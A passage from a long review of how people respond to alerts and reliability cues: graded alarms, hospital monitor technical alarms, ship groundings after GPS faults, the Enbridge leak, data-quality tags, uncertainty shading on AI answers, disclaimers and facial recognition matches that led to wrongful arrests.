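| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With the graded versions, students answered every red alert and made fewer wrong decisions overall because they made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and a miss is usually the more serious error. About six of the 34 least likely alerts in the last version were true, and students ignored almost all of them. Designers who add a "possible problem" category can expect people to ignore it.

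Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have treated the three types of alert as two, responding to red and amber and ignoring yellow. If so, an ordinary alarm that went off only for red and amber cases might have worked just as well.

Two studies of cockpit displays that warn of nearby aircraft found no advantage in graded alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a task similar to flying while watching for conflicts, and three levels of alert were no better than two. Colcombe's dissertation, which Wickens supervised, found that graded alerts did not offset the harm from a detector set to give more false alarms. Graded alerts may help most when people have only the alert to act on, as the students in the chemical plant did.

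### When an alert is both easy to miss and hard to believe

Designers often make their least certain alerts the least visible, so when people ignore one, it is hard to tell whether they missed it or didn't believe it. Missing alerts and disbelieving them may also make each other worse.

In the SEEV model, people look more often at places that have been useful to them. Suppose false alerts reduce the share of noticed alerts that people act on from 80% to 40%. If people still notice half of the alerts, the overall response rate falls from 40% to 20%. If they also look less often at that part of the screen and notice only a quarter of the alerts, the rate falls to 10%. They would still hear an audible alert, even if they distrusted it.

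Low visibility could also help preserve trust in an alert, since people can't be annoyed by false alerts they never see. The closest evidence comes from Wickens and Colcombe, who varied both how readily the alert went off and whether it used sound. As false alerts became more common, pilots complied less and did better at the flying task, apparently because they were ignoring the alerts. The audible alerts may also have drawn attention away from flying. Colcombe's dissertation instead found that more false alarms worsened performance on the other tasks. Both studies compared sound with a visual display, rather than comparing silent alerts that were more or less visible. No known experiment has varied both the visibility of a silent alert and the share of alerts that were true.

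A reviewer who ignores quiet alerts may also never learn that they have become more reliable, a disadvantage that these laboratory studies could not capture. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found that people's response rates depended on how reliable they thought an alarm was. In the chemical-plant experiments, participants learned an alarm's reliability from feedback in practice sessions, and the researchers then told them the true figures. A reviewer at work usually finds out only by opening the flags. For example, if engineers cut the detector's false-positive rate from 15% to 5%, its flags would become well worth checking, but a reviewer who had given up on them would have no way of knowing.

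## What do people do when a system says its own input has failed?

A reviewer who has given up on a detector may not learn that it has improved or that it has stopped working. Monitoring systems lose data when an electrode comes loose, a battery runs down or an antenna cable breaks. Many then give a technical alarm, which warns of a problem with the equipment itself.

Equipment alarms are easy to put off because, as far as anyone knows, the patient is fine or the ship is on course. But the equipment that would reveal a problem has failed or is about to. Until someone repairs it, the absence of other alarms no longer suggests that all is well, though people may still assume that it does.

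### Silent messages in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm at 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days, including the silent ones that earlier studies had left out. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

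Technical alarms accounted for 791,632 of the total, and nearly 80% of them were silent text messages. That is about 308 silent technical messages per occupied bed per day, or one every five minutes.

The most common message, "Artifact", appeared 538,277 times. It means noise is disturbing the heart signal, but the monitor still checks for dangerous rhythms. If the noise continues, the message changes to "Arrhythmia Suspend", a continuous foghorn tone starts, and the monitor stops detecting abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. A nurse might prevent this by dealing with the noise while the alert is still silent, for example by replacing an electrode. Drew and colleagues suggested testing that idea, but noted that fresh electrodes will not help if the patient's movement is causing the noise.

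Another kind of silent message, such as "Lead I Fail", is hard to act on even for a nurse who reads it. A lead here is a view of the heart that the monitor calculates from several electrodes. "Lead I Fail" means the nurse should check the electrodes for the right and left arms, while "Lead V Fail" means checking all five. Drew and colleagues believe that few nurses know which electrodes make up Lead I, though they did not test this. They propose that the monitor measure each electrode's electrical contact and show which one needs attention.

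A bad signal can also set off a false alarm. In one false alarm for a dangerously fast rhythm, six of the seven leads showed what looked like a cardiac emergency, probably because the patient was brushing their teeth, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. But only 9% of the false rhythm alarms the team examined came with a poor signal, so better noise detection would have prevented few of them.

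### How long do the gaps last?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured response times for some of the 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. About 85% of the alarms were technical, but the study reports no response times for those. All the alarms beeped, so the results provide little evidence about how people respond to silent messages.

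The technical alarms may have slowed responses to the clinical ones. For every 100 extra alarms an hour, staff took less than a second longer to confirm a severe clinical alarm but about 21 seconds longer to confirm a less severe one. But busy hours have more patients as well as more alarms, so the alarms were not necessarily the cause.

Nobody in these departments had the job of watching the central monitors. Almost all 20 staff interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, although they felt the nurse was probably answerable in the end. One physician said that when the nurse was away, colleagues might not react because each assumed the alarm was someone else's problem.

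Staff seem to fix many technical faults quickly when they are close to the patient. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) analysed alarms from eight operating rooms in Helsinki, where an anaesthetist or specialist nurse watches each patient. Technical alarms made up 71.5% of the total, and those for detached electrodes lasted 33 seconds on average. The paper also cites a study in which staff acted within five minutes on 18% of technical alarms but only 5% of alarms about the patient. One reason for the difference may be that a detached sensor usually stays detached until someone replaces it, whereas a brief dip in blood oxygen often corrects itself.

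*Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* gives a median duration of 7 seconds for technical alarms and a mean of 221.5 seconds. The median can hide the dangerous cases, since some alarms lasted far longer.

A few very long alarms can produce a difference like this between the mean and the median. Suppose 99 alarms last 7 seconds each and the hundredth lasts six hours. The median is still 7 seconds, but the mean is 223 seconds, and the one long alarm accounts for 97% of the total time. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* recorded some durations of several days, which the researchers considered unrealistic, so the true mean was probably lower than the reported one.

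The risk to the patient depends on that total time. In San Francisco, 17 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during about 48,000 hours of monitoring, or roughly one every 2,800 hours. At that rate, the chance of an arrest is about 1 in 300,000 during a 33-second gap and about 1 in 950 during a three-hour gap. By the rule for deciding whether a flag is worth checking, a nurse can reasonably finish what she is doing before she reattaches an electrode, but the danger is that she forgets to reattach it or never knew it had come off.

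Many of these alarms also have a harmless cause. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* found that alarms for detached electrodes were more than twice as frequent in COVID-19 units as in others, possibly because staff removed the electrodes whenever they turned a patient over. Nurses who cause most of these alarms themselves have little reason to think the next one signals a problem.

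Better equipment can shorten the gaps. Thomas, Linnér and Dardashti (2025), in *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring*, connected 49 heart-surgery patients to two monitoring systems at once. The hospital's usual cabled monitor lost its signal for 584 seconds a day, compared with 114 seconds for the wireless patches. The maker of the patches sponsored the study. The usual monitor also does not store its alert about an unreadable heart signal in the alarm history, which makes it harder for a hospital to check later how often monitoring failed.

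### Deaths after unanswered technical alarms

*State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* (Kowalczyk, 2011) describes cases since 2005 in which hospital staff did not respond properly to heart monitor alarms. At least three involved leads-off alarms, which signal detached electrodes, and another three involved a low battery or other malfunction.

In 2006, doctors at MetroWest Medical Center put an elderly man on a monitor because they feared he might have a heart attack. The next morning, a nurse found him slumped in a chair without a pulse. The crisis alarm had not sounded because the monitor's cables had slipped off his chest nearly three hours earlier. A leads-off alarm had sounded, but someone silenced it without reattaching the cables, and staff either did not hear the later beeps or ignored them.

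Leads-off alarms in some of the other cases were hard to hear. At one hospital the alarm was soft, at another it was a low-pitched beep, and at a third someone had turned the volume down. While the electrodes are off, the monitor cannot give its louder alarm for a stopped heart, so the leads-off alarm is the only warning staff will get. That is the risk of making the leads-off alarm gentler, which otherwise seems sensible because most detached electrodes do no harm.

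In some cases, a more noticeable sound would not have been enough. At UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester in January 2007, a monitor's low-battery alarm sounded for about 75 minutes, but nobody replaced the battery. The battery died at 5:08 a.m. At 5:50, a nursing assistant found the patient, 77-year-old Madeline Warner, without a heart rhythm. Her cardiologist told state investigators that treatment would not have saved her even if the monitor had been working.

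The hospital changed its alarm system so that low-battery warnings go to the pager or mobile phone of the patient's own nurse (Kowalczyk, 2011). If that nurse does not respond within a minute, every nurse on the unit gets a page. This avoids one weakness of alerting a whole group from the start, because one nurse is clearly responsible for the first minute, and the others know when they are paged that she has not answered.

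UMass Memorial also reduced the number of alarms. It replaced its $1 leads with $14 leads that rarely fall off, which significantly cut leads-off alarms. A review found that 40% of its monitored patients did not need a monitor under cardiologists' criteria, and the hospital planned new guidelines for doctors who order monitors.

Kowalczyk gives no figures for how nurses responded to the pages. In August 2010, another patient died at UMass Memorial after alarms about a fast heart rate and possible breathing problems went unanswered for nearly an hour. It is unclear whether the paging system covered those alarms at the time.

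### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On a ship, a failed input can go unnoticed for much longer. On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

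The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) traces the ship's position error to its GPS antenna cable, which separated about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. It did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so the plotted position never jumped suspiciously.

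The receiver signalled the switch in four ways, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), and none of them worked:

- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officers on watch probably could not hear it.
- It showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, in very small letters on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide.
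- It changed a data-quality tag in its output from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's programming did not check the tag, so the autopilot went on steering by the estimated position and the main console looked the same as before.
- It closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The autopilot's manufacturer had understood that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would take over if GPS failed. Nobody had told the company that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning instead.

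The letters "DR" and "SOL" stayed on the screen for more than 30 hours. All the watch officers testified that they knew what the symbols meant but had not seen them. Yet they plotted the ship's position every hour from GPS figures, presumably read from the same small screen. The Boeing 747 pilots in Mumaw's experiment similarly tracked their altitude and speed but missed false labels on the same display.

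The officers' trust in the GPS also led them to explain away better evidence. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place he expected and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it was probably a different buoy that marked a shoal. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but because the GPS showed the ship on course, he told the captain he had. He then took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

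The NTSB blamed this overreliance and poor training as well as the equipment. It recommended that critical alarms on a ship's bridge sound until someone silences them, and concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It also recommended that navigation systems check for invalid data, compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew to any large difference.

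The comparison is probably the stronger safeguard because it can reveal a wrong position even if the receiver has not detected its own failure. Officers cannot be relied on to make the comparison themselves. The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C twice on the afternoon of the accident and found them about a mile apart. After the grounding, the captain discovered an error of at least 15 miles, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

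### Acknowledged alarms on the Marco Polo

A more recent accident suggests that requiring officers to silence an alarm is not enough. On 22 October 2023, the ferry *Marco Polo* ran aground on its way from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in southern Sweden. SHK, the Swedish accident investigation authority, announced in *Utredningen om Marco Polos grundstötning klar* (2025) that the chain of events began with a fault in a GPS receiver. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) summarises SHK's full report.

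Several alarms about the fault were sounding at 2 a.m., when one officer took over the watch from another. The alarms kept returning for ten minutes and fell silent once acknowledged, and nobody took further action. The departing officer had seen similar faults before and had noticed that the ship's other GPS receiver was working. He assumed his replacement knew what to do, but did not check. The electronic chart kept showing a position based on dead reckoning.

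At 5:13 a.m. the ferry hit a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The crew did not realise it had touched the bottom. One radar displayed "Dead Reckoned" beside the ship's position, but the captain went by the electronic chart, which showed the ferry on its planned route. He steered for what he thought was the channel into port and ran aground again 11 minutes after the first impact. Even then, the chart showed water 30 metres deep. A rescue coordinator on shore, who could see the ship's tracking signal, had to tell him where he was.

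Unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver, the ferry's equipment gave repeated alarms, which people heard and acknowledged. Acknowledging an alarm silenced it but did not restore the signal. The fault lasted more than three hours, while the alarms lasted ten minutes, around the time one officer was handing over responsibility to another. The officers also worked 12-hour watches, which the Nautical Institute considers much too long for safety.

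### Real leak alarms that Enbridge dismissed

The officers on both ships trusted data they should have doubted. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a correct alarm on faulty equipment.

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, at the end of a planned shutdown. Alarms appeared almost at once in the company's control room in Edmonton, Canada, but staff did not recognise the leak for more than 17 hours, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). They restarted the pipeline twice in that time, and the restarts released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons of oil that escaped. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

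Enbridge's leak-detection software calculated how much oil should be flowing through the pipeline and gave an alarm if the measured flow differed too much. Staff knew that the software was unreliable during "column separation", when low pressure lets a bubble of vapour form in the oil, and they decided that a bubble was causing the alarms.

However, a leak can also cause the software to show column separation, because oil escaping from a burst pipe leaves a void. Staff were therefore treating a possible symptom of the leak as a reason to disregard the leak alarm.

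Past experience made their explanation seem likely. One of the analysts who interpreted the alarms said that column separation caused three of the five calls he received in a typical shift. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, a pipeline expert said that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. But staff had attributed only three alarms on this pipeline to column separation in the previous year, and none of those bubbles had been near Marshall. Bubbles also usually form where a pipeline changes height, and the land near Marshall is fairly flat.

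The analyst's choice of words also mattered. Enbridge instructed analysts to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision about restarting to the operator. Before the second restart, the analyst instead told a shift leader that the alarm was "false", which implied that there was no leak to look for. If the analyst had called the software unreliable, staff would have needed other evidence to decide whether there was a leak.

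The other evidence pointed to a leak. During the first restart, the operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour only about 71,000 gallons had reached the far end. If the pipe had only contained a bubble, the oil should have filled the space and raised the pressure, which a shift leader had estimated would take 20 minutes. But the pressure near the break stayed close to zero. The operator told a colleague that either the pipeline had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

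Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when control-room staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments while a burst pipeline spilled 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota. The company then required staff to shut down a pipeline if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. In 2010, a shift leader followed a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after the estimated time for refilling the pipe had passed. The first restart lasted about an hour.

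On the morning after the break, a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager thought this was unnecessary, partly because nobody had called Enbridge about a leak, although residents had been calling emergency services about a smell since the previous evening. An hour later, a gas company worker reported oil in a creek, and Enbridge began closing valves within minutes.

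The NTSB (2012) recommended that Enbridge train its control-room staff as teams and make leak detection accurate during shutdowns, restarts and column separation, the conditions in which staff had learned to disregard it.

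## Does marking information as unreliable change the decision?

Before the second restart of Enbridge's pipeline, an analyst called the leak alarm "false", and his colleagues stopped taking it into account. Many databases and some AI systems attach milder labels to their own contents, called data-quality tags, which show how far to trust a value, for example with an accuracy score of 40 out of 100.

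Staff can respond to a technical alarm about a loose electrode by reattaching it, and they know the problem is fixed when the signal returns. Someone who sees a tag marking a value as unreliable is expected to give the value less weight rather than repair anything. The tag usually doesn't specify how much less, and nobody else can see whether she has done so. Researchers have therefore mostly judged tags by whether people who see them choose differently from people who don't.

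### Choosing an apartment

The early experiments used a familiar decision, picking an apartment from a table of listings. Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999), in *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, gave some participants no information about the quality of the data, some a label with two possible values, and some a numerical score. When the alternatives differed clearly, adding the label or score changed which one participants preferred as a group, and they still largely agreed. But the table held only eight alternatives, far fewer than a real database would hold.

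*The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes* (Shanks, 2001) raised the number to 100. Undergraduates at the University of Melbourne compared apartments on attributes such as rent, commuting time, parking and number of rooms. Some also saw an accuracy score for each attribute, which was particularly poor for commuting time.

The software made each student use one of two methods. Under the additive method, it scored each apartment on every attribute and ranked the apartments by total score. Under elimination by attributes, it sorted the apartments by whichever attribute the student put first, and used the next attribute only to break ties. Tags changed the students' choices under elimination by attributes but had no significant effect under the additive method.

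A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three apartments have these scores out of 10, where a higher score is better:

| Apartment | Commute | Rent | Size | Total | Total without commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 13 |

An unchanged choice is weak evidence that someone ignored a tag, because a tag's effect on the choice also depends on how the person chooses. Suppose a tag persuades two people to disregard commuting time. The first adds up the scores and picks A with or without commuting time. The second would have sorted by commuting time and picked B, but he sorts by rent instead and picks C.

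The students' timings support this reading. Students using the additive method took 9.1 minutes on average with tags and 6.1 minutes without. Tags made almost no difference to the time for those using elimination by attributes. Shanks suggests that people can quickly decide to leave a doubtful attribute out of a sort, but find it harder to judge how one doubtful attribute affects a total.

Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, found that people used information about data quality more as they progressed from novice to professional. They recommended data quality tags for managers without experience in the particular field, presumably because those with it already know which figures to distrust.

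### Why people use a figure they know is poor

Rosanne Price and Graeme Shanks suspected that people in the earlier experiments had interpreted the tags differently, since a bare score for "reliability" could mean several things. They interviewed nine people who made decisions from data at work, one of whom said she would not trust a tag unless someone explained how it had been worked out. In *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* (2011), they then repeated the apartment task with 62 postgraduates. They replaced the scores with traffic lights and a written explanation, and gave commuting time a red light.

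The clearer tags had no significant effect on choices under either method. Of the 33 people who saw them, only two left out commuting time because of the red light. Another 28 understood the warning and used the figure anyway. Some planned to visit the apartment and could check the journey then. Others assumed the figure was probably not far wrong, and one said it was "all that was available".

These are good reasons, because a commute listed as 20 minutes still distinguishes an apartment from one listed at 60, even if the figure could be off by 10. The red light marked the figure as poor but didn't show how large the error might be, so people had to guess how much weight to give it. A tag that read "may be wrong by 10 minutes" would have been easier to use, though even more people might then have kept the figure.

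The experiment is weaker evidence that tags have no effect on choices at all, because each group had only 14 to 17 people. Under the additive method, 12 of 15 people without tags chose the most popular apartment, compared with 8 of 16 with tags. A real difference of that size would matter, but experiments with groups this small often miss one. Participants' statements about commuting time are more direct evidence that few of them acted on the warning.

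The tags did slow people down. Under the additive method, the average time rose from 4.1 to 6.4 minutes, even though nearly everyone seemed to be ignoring the tags. To find out why, Price and Shanks asked 13 people to think aloud while choosing, in a study they first reported in *Data Quality Tags and Decision-making* (2009). People with tags spent 29% of their time working out what the task was and which attributes to use, compared with 16% for people without them. Two people with tags said repeatedly that they should not be considering commuting time, and then used it. So people had noticed the tags, understood them and thought about them, which a comparison of final choices would not have shown.

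Training may help people benefit more from data-quality tags. Moges, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2016) found in *Determining the use of data quality metadata (DQM) for decision making purposes* that people with some awareness of data quality used tags more and made more accurate decisions than people with none, though they may also have been better at the task for other reasons. Using the tags also made decisions less efficient, and the team advised organisations to test tags in their own setting before paying to maintain them.

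### Shading the doubtful parts of an AI answer

A listing's commuting time is one number, but an answer from a language model can contain a dozen claims, some correct and some invented. Software can estimate the model's uncertainty about each part of the answer and mark the doubtful ones. This should be more useful than a warning about the whole answer because it shows the reader which parts to check.

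In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested the idea on 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers written in advance by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

One group saw the answers unmarked. A second saw a single bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a number for each step, and a fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

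| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the marks made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, though a warning should do the opposite. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was correct and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong.

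The marks may be part of the problem. The shading showed how improbable each word was when the model wrote it, not how likely the claim was to be false. A true sentence can be shaded because it contains an unusual drug name, while a false sentence made of common words may have hardly any shading. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which they note are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. More accurate estimates might have improved the decisions.

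People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked other sources less often. They clicked on a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people without marks, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. The team suggests that the diagram let participants judge the answer without looking elsewhere. These participants were also less confident in their own answers, so the diagram seems to have made them doubtful but less inclined to check. The versions also differed in their layout and in how the software calculated uncertainty, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences.

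Marking some parts of an answer also affects how people read the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may wrongly assume unmarked text has been checked. Some methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. These methods leave a false claim unmarked if the model repeats it every time.

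Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false, and the software marks two of the false claims and two true ones. A reader who checks only the marked claims finds two errors in four checks. If she picked claims at random, she would need to check ten to find two errors on average. But a reader who would have checked all 20 without the marks, and now checks only the marked claims, misses two errors, which may be the ones the model stated most confidently.

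Using a second model to judge the first has so far produced only a modest signal of errors. *HoT* (2025) describes a way to make a model highlight the facts it takes from a question, and warns that the highlights could fool people into accepting wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated each highlight. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones, but it also gave high confidence to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, so someone reading a wrong answer would still see mostly reassuring marks.

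Some plain-language statements of uncertainty can work better than shading. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective.

### Notices that appear on every answer

Most chatbots also display a general notice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for example, one version of an AI adviser ended every piece of advice with the same reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context.

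A notice like this can't help readers tell a good answer from a bad one. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, 5% of the answers with the notice are wrong too. The notice can only make readers more careful in general, and regular users probably already knew that the model makes mistakes.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) measured how much disclaimers influenced people's judgement of information from AI. The average influence score was 3.11 when the disclaimer was in a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The measure is questionable, because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, but the result gives no evidence that the banner had an effect. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said they trusted the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

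In the survey behind *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents consistently rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" lower than direct requests to "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". The survey measured which wording people preferred, though, and they may not act on the requests they prefer.

Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations did reduce excessive trust. A notice may have some effect when people first see it, but lose that effect once they see it under every answer.

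### Facial recognition matches as "leads"

US police forces have relied on a general notice in cases where a mistake can put someone in jail. A detective uploads a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and facial recognition software returns the most similar faces in a database of mugshots or driving licences. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else, a point made in a lawsuit described in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

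Facial recognition results often come with a warning. Michigan State Police sent Detroit detectives a match for a man who had stolen watches from a shop. The report stated in bold capitals that it was "not a positive identification", and added that the match was only a lead and "not probable cause for arrest", according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Software Finally Gets Around To Getting An Innocent Person Arrested*. Detroit police still arrested the matched man, Robert Williams, who was innocent.

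This caution appears on a report about one person, but it is a general notice because it applies equally to good and bad matches. Unlike a chatbot's disclaimer, it includes an instruction, which is to find other evidence before making an arrest.

The best evidence on how often police make arrests based on facial recognition alone comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked the detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

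The investigation counted 15 departments that had made at least one arrest without other evidence, but it didn't measure what share of arrests lacked such evidence. Nobody can currently calculate that share, because few departments keep records of their searches. Still, the finding shows that ignoring the caution was not confined to a few careless officers.

The Post also found eight wrongful arrests. Police had not checked alibis in six and had failed to collect key evidence in five, according to a summary by Fortune (2025). By September 2026, at least 16 wrongful arrests were known, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* Garvie (2023) said that a match is often a lead "only on paper" and in practice the main evidence of identity.

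In one of the eight cases, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He had been cashing a genuine cheque on the same day as the fraud. Checking the time of the transaction would have caught the mistake, but a warning that the face match might be wrong would not have.

### Line-ups, scores and missing cautions

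Many officers who acted on a wrong match had looked for more evidence by putting the matched person's photograph in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. The line-up is not independent of the match, even though it seems to satisfy the caution. The software has searched a huge collection for the face most like the culprit's, so an innocent person it finds will probably look like him. The other people in the line-up usually look less like him, and a witness who picks the closest face will repeat the software's mistake. ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

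City policy in St. Louis described facial recognition results as "nonscientific" and said officers should not use them as the sole basis for any decision. In one case there, the software matched Christopher Gatlin to a blurred picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask. Police showed a line-up to a security guard who had told them he remembered almost nothing of the attack because it had injured his brain. He first pointed to someone else, then chose Gatlin after prompting from a detective. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. The lead detective later said in court that he did not believe this had been a reliable way to identify a suspect.

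A number next to the match can also undermine the caution. The software flagged Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant 300 miles away. The figure measures how similar two pictures look, and a stranger can score highly, but many people would read it as a 93% chance that Dillon was guilty.

A former security officer at a casino in Reno, Nevada, said he had received up to a dozen false facial recognition matches a day with similarity scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. He estimated that close to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10% were. In 2023, a Reno police officer arrested Jason Killinger because of one of the casino's matches, although Killinger was carrying a driving licence with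 his photograph and a different name. According to the amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none. Graded alarms in the chemical-plant experiments helped because their labels matched how often each kind of alert was true, but a similarity score doesn't necessarily reflect how often a match is correct.

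The warning may also never reach the judge who approves the arrest. A detective who reads the report writes a new document to request a warrant and is not required to copy the warning into it. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Similarly, the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* marked its position as invalid, but the autopilot used the position without checking the mark.

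In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo were investigating the same series of bank frauds, and a facial recognition search matched a photograph to Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because they had nothing to corroborate the match. A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and Lipps spent nearly six months in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that the software's makers and the state's policies warned against relying on a match alone. If her account is right, the two departments had the same information but treated an uncorroborated lead differently.

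### Changes to the rules by 2026

Some places have replaced the advice with a prohibition. Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 and to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant for someone the software has identified. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the city's police also no longer make arrests based on line-ups generated from a facial recognition search.

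Porcha Woodruff, the woman in White's report, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking she had not committed. The victim had picked her from a line-up that police assembled after a facial recognition search. A judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025, finding that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit's new rule would prohibit an arrest based on that identification, but the court did not treat it as clearly inadequate evidence.

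A federal judge in Kentucky took a firmer line in November 2026, in a case where police had not even held a line-up. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had been at work in Nebraska when someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the detective told the court that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition. The judge saw good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had given a full account.

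Florence already had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Post had also found four earlier arrests there without independent corroboration. The ruling only allows Osorio's lawsuit to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing, but the ruling means an officer who disregards the caution can be sued personally. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Detroit's rule and the New Jersey bill both apply when someone requests or approves an arrest, and a supervisor or judge can then ask for the missing evidence.

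### The Antarctic ozone readings

Detectives gave doubtful matches too much weight. Marking data as suspect carries the opposite risk, that people will discount a reading that is correct.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey announced that ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen steeply each spring. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. According to a popular story, NASA missed this decline because its software threw away the low readings as errors.

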